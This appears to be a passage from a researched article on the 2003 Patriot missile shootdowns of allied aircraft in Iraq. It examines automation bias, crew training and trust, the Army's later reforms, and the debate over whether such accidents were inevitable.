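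The new rule protected aircraft but weakened missile defence. Hawley thought it effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because a battery often has too little time to get approval before a ballistic missile lands. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot had to stop, so nobody found out what harm the delay would have done. As of 2017, the Air Force still held engagement authority for all Patriot shots.

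The Army later added a setting called Weapon Safe to replace the practice of keeping launchers in standby. When it is on, an operator must consent explicitly to each engagement, so crews can prepare their launchers without setting off an automatic shot. On 2 April, Weapon Safe would have stopped Echo's launchers from firing when the tactical director ordered them to get ready. It might not have saved White, because the operators who would have had to consent already believed they were under attack.

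## Why did crews trust the system, and could training have changed that?

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, sent an email asking how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Colleagues forwarded it to Hawley at the Army Research Laboratory. Vane wanted to know how accidents like the two shootdowns had become almost inevitable in Patriot units. Official boards had already reconstructed the shootdowns step by step, and he did not want that repeated.

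Vane already suspected that part of the problem was operators who lacked vigilance, took in too little of what their displays showed, and had an "absolute trust in automation". Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn of 2004 reading the boards' documents, interviewing people around Fort Bliss and watching crews train. In October the team briefed Vane on a chain of causes that began with Patriot's designers, long before the war.

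### How the Army taught trust

Hawley calls the first link "undisciplined automation". The designers automated every function they could and left the rest to the operators. Nobody worked out what those jobs were, whether people could do them, or how to train them. One job was catching the computer's classification errors. The Army assumed that operators could do this but never tested the assumption.

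Operators need to know that a system makes errors before they can catch them, but Patriot training and procedures did not include the pre-war test findings on misclassification. Crews could therefore go on believing that the system would never confuse an aircraft with a missile. The culture of Patriot units, which Hawley describes as "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question," encouraged this belief.

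Training rewarded speed too. The Army's board of inquiry criticised it for emphasising "rote drills" over judgement. Crews learned to fight an air battle much as they learned to set up their equipment, by mastering a fixed routine, and their units graded them on it. A crew could do well without ever facing a track that might be wrong. Before the invasion, two soldiers from Echo Battery, neither involved in the shootdown, told Riggs what the job demanded. Both mentioned quick thinking first, though one added staying calm and making the right decision.

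The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in the control vans and battalion command posts, and it had cut training after the 1991 war. The board concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

The last link in the causal chain is automation bias, or relying too heavily on an automated system's output and checking it too little. Hawley puts little of the blame on the crews.

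This explanation is convincing for Patriot units in general, because pre-war test results and the Army's own board support its main links. It is less certain as an account of what happened in a particular van, because the team did not set out to reinvestigate the incidents, its conclusion closely matched what Vane suspected at the start, and Hawley had been warning against automatic mode since 1992. The explanation fits the Tornado case well, since a newly trained crew accepted a kind of error that tests had already exposed. It is harder to apply to the battalion that shot down the F/A-18, because its crews had been seeing false missiles for weeks.

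### Crews that held fire

Shortly after Echo's missiles hit White's jet, Alpha Battery, about 100 miles south of Echo, nearly shot down the second F/A-18. Riggs's sources say the aircraft's symbol on Alpha's display suddenly changed from an unknown target to a ballistic missile. Alpha had orders to launch, but its officers looked more closely at the flight data and held fire. The next day, Echo's display showed 15 ballistic missiles at once, but its commanders did not trust the system and did not fire.

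The crews do not seem to have trusted the computer absolutely. If there were hundreds of false tracks, as Riggs reports, the batteries fired at almost none of them. Sometimes the status of the launchers may have prevented firing, or the track may have vanished too soon. But crews that believed every missile symbol would probably have fired far more often.

Neither case clearly shows what a better crew could have done in Echo's place. Alpha was farther to the rear and had more time. It must also have had its launchers in standby or its system in semi-automatic mode, because Patriot would have fired before the officers finished looking if it had been in automatic mode with launchers ready. The 15 missiles on Echo's display were much easier to doubt than a single one, since Patriot engaged only nine Iraqi missiles in the whole war. The battery may also have known by then that it had hit a Navy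 jet.

The crews seem to have trusted some symbols and doubted others. According to Riggs, soldiers in the battalion had struggled to work out for themselves how to tell a false track from a real one. Weeks of experience with phantoms may have made the symbol on 2 April more believable, because it lacked the signs of a false track that crews had learned to look for.

### What could Echo's crew have doubted?

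The most useful check was the target's speed, but the missiles left before anyone at Echo had looked at it.

The crew may have had an earlier clue. In a paper for CNA (2018), a US research organisation, Larry Lewis writes that Patriot had been tracking White's jet as unknown before the system misclassified it as a ballistic missile. The operator who ordered the launchers to operate had not been monitoring the available information and did not examine the track before giving the order. If Lewis is right, someone who had followed the track from the start would have seen an aircraft's symbol change to a missile's, a very good reason for doubt. But if the missile was a phantom with a separate track, there would have been no such change to see. Lewis also says that information identifying the jet as friendly was available, which is hard to reconcile with the Navy letter's account that the AWACS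 identification never reached the Patriot operators.

Even if the clue was there, an operator had to be watching that symbol at the right moment. Hawley argues that people are very poor at monitoring an automated system for hours while nothing happens, and slow to regain their grasp of the situation when something does. Training can teach operators what to look for but cannot remove these weaknesses.

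Crews could not have practised on phantom tracks, because Raytheon's trainer in Kuwait could not reproduce them. They could, however, have practised on aircraft that the computer mislabelled as missiles, because testers already knew about those errors. That might have taught them to check speed habitually before readying a launcher.

The clearest gap in the crews' knowledge was about the launchers. Units had begun combining standby launchers with automatic mode at most ten days earlier, so peacetime courses probably had not taught that an order to make the launchers ready was now in effect an order to fire. A short briefing and a changed order could have made that clear, but they would not have helped if the tactical director intended to shoot.

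Doubting the system is also risky, because a crew that stops to question every missile symbol will sometimes hesitate over a real missile. Echo's crew had reason to fear a chemical warhead. Alpha was 100 miles away, so it could wait at much less risk.

People also make this kind of mistake without automation. Lewis describes two American A-10 pilots who saw a convoy near Basra on 28 March 2003. They noticed something orange on the vehicles, thought it might be a panel marking friendly forces, and asked their controller, who said no friendly forces were nearby. They decided the orange objects were rockets, which they had expected to find, and attacked. The convoy was British, and one soldier died. The pilots had doubted what they saw and checked, as a better-trained Patriot crew might have done, but the wrong answer made them more confident, much as the command post's confirmation did for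 Echo.

### What the Army changed

The Defense Science Board called for "more operator involvement and control", with changes to Patriot's software, displays and training. The board's full report, as quoted by Hawley, also recommended that crews train on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises".

The Army's main response was a new Fire Coordination Centre inside the battalion command post. If it worked, this centre would decide whether to fire, instead of the existing command post and the two people in each battery's van. It had to give its staff a better picture of the battle within the few seconds that a missile engagement might allow.

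The model for it was the combat information centre on the Navy's Aegis cruisers, where a larger team directs a ship's weapons. That arrangement had failed in 1988, when the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Ding (2024) recounts in *Machine Failing*, a study of software in military accidents, that the ship's computer correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them. During development, an engineer had fought for a display that would show whether an aircraft's altitude was rising or falling. Without it, the crew had to compare successive readings during a battle. Patriot had a similar weakness, since the speed figure that might have exposed the error was not on the main display, and giving crews more control does little good if they cannot see the information they need in time.

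The Army tested the new centre in 2006, along with software meant to correct the faults found in Iraq. Hawley's team, which evaluated the human side, watched the test unit prepare from autumn 2005. The soldiers completed their scheduled training but did not reach the required standard. In the test, fratricides (presumably simulated) were again far too common, as were lost network connections and tracks that the system dropped or matched wrongly.

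The test showed that this combination of crews and equipment was still unsafe, but not how much of the trouble came from the software and how much from poorly prepared soldiers. Testers also rewrote events to work around the crews' weaknesses, which made the results even harder to interpret. Army evaluators concluded that the Army's training standard did not prepare operators well enough for the new software. According to Hawley, however, the request to release the software for use mostly ignored the human problems.

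Army rules help explain why equipment problems got more attention than training problems. When a test exposed an equipment fault, the programme manager had to submit a "get well" plan, and an evaluator monitored progress. If the test exposed poor training, the same evaluator could tell the responsible commands but believed it had no authority to demand a plan from them. Developers could therefore describe a design problem as a training problem and leave it for others to solve. Hawley found that most such problems in Patriot's earlier tests never got solved.

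Hawley's team worked with the Army's air defence school to demonstrate a different kind of training. Expert instructors led crews from the battalion that had shot down the F/A-18 through "deliberate practice", a method meant to build judgement as well as routine skills. Hawley reported in Armed Forces Journal that the results were good. The Army then let units acquire the training equipment but did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered more important. Soldiers also left the job too soon. Research suggests that an operator needs several years of full-time work to become competent.

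Later tests showed the same weakness in training. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office of operational testing, reported for fiscal year 2013 that training "remains inadequate to prepare operators for complex Patriot engagements" and that this had also been true in the two previous software tests, including the one in 2006. Before the latest test, which ran from May 2012 to January 2013, the Army had transferred many of the test unit's experienced operators to deploying units. DOT&E again urged the Army to test Patriot in joint exercises with large numbers of different aircraft, conditions closer to the crowded sky of 2003.

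By 2017, according to Hawley, the Army had made some progress. It had accepted that the system could be wrong, increased oversight of decisions to fire, and begun using incidents like those of 2003 to teach trainees to question the computer's labels. But courses were not much longer, and operators still left their posts before they became truly proficient. Similar accidents still occurred when tests departed from the script. Outside the demonstration, the Army had not adopted the kind of training that Hawley's team recommended, so the repeated failures do not prove that better training would be useless.

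### Was an accident bound to happen?

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst who wrote the preface to Hawley's 2017 report, sees the shootdowns as a warning about automated weapons in general. He thinks such systems are brittle, and that the people supervising them hand their judgement over to the machine and miss its errors. Better procedures can make accidents rarer but cannot eliminate them in a system this complex. Ding quotes Scharre's conclusion that "normal accidents also can occur in military systems".

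Charles Perrow, who coined the term "normal accident", argued that accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can fully predict and are so tightly linked that a small failure spreads before people can intervene. The launch on 2 April fits this description because two settings that seemed sensible combined to cause it and left no time for a correction.

Perrow's theory implies that some accident will happen, but gives little indication of how often. If better training had halved the number of shootdowns, one aircraft might have returned safely, and the theory could still have been right.

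Hawley also calls the shootdowns normal accidents, but considers errors of this kind predictable. Hawley says specialists can predict the kinds of mistakes people will make with a system, but not when or how many. A specialist who had worked on the Army's investigation went further, telling Hawley that a paper Hawley wrote in 1992 had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot". That is generous, because Hawley could hardly have foreseen phantom missiles in a general paper on people and automation, though Hawley could foresee that crews would fail to question them. Hawley also points to organisations that run dangerous systems with few accidents, such as nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks, where crews stay constantly alert to possible failures. In Hawley's judgement, Patriot units did not meet that standard in 2003 and still did not in 2017.

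Ding thinks that the theory of normal accidents and the focus on well-run organisations both start too late, after the system has been developed. The Army and Raytheon developed Patriot's software in a fixed sequence, from written requirements to design, coding and testing, so operators could comment only when major changes had become too expensive. Hawley told Ding about an early control panel so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded the panel anyway because it had already spent the money. In the 1991 war, a timing error caused a Patriot to miss a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

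This argument is stronger for the Tornado than for the F/A-18. Testers had found the error that led to the Tornado's loss, and the developers had time to correct it. Ding concedes that ghost tracks from neighbouring radars would have been hard to discover during development, and that the F/A-18 is the Patriot case that best fits Perrow's theory. Earlier advice from operators might still have led developers to put speed on the main display or make automatic mode less abrupt. Ding also doubts that more experienced crews would have greatly reduced the risk, because they had too little time and information to overrule the computer. That is probably true of Echo's crew, but less so of the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, who had about a minute.

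Ding and Hawley disagree less than this suggests. Ding relies heavily on Hawley's evidence, and both complain that the Pentagon tests weapons with their users too late to change the design. But Hawley expects expert crews to matter even with a better design, while Ding regards reliance on them as a way of coping with risks that developers should have removed.

Lewis looks at the decisions commanders make before a crew sees a target. Lewis's CNA paper addresses diplomats discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations, some of whom wanted a human to approve every shot. Lewis argues that this would not be enough, because people often misidentify targets under pressure. In Afghanistan after 2009, US and allied forces reduced civilian casualties partly by studying normal activity in an area before an operation, so soldiers had fewer judgements to make during it. The evidence comes from ground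 operations and air strikes rather than missile defence, but the reasoning applies to Patriot.

Before 2 April, commanders could have reconsidered automatic fire, given how many friendly aircraft were flying. They could also have set up safe return corridors, which the Defense Science Board later recommended, and told every battery and aircrew about the false tracks in Jordan and Kuwait. Semi-automatic fire would have slowed the response to a real missile, and corridors would have restricted pilots, but a warning would have had few drawbacks.
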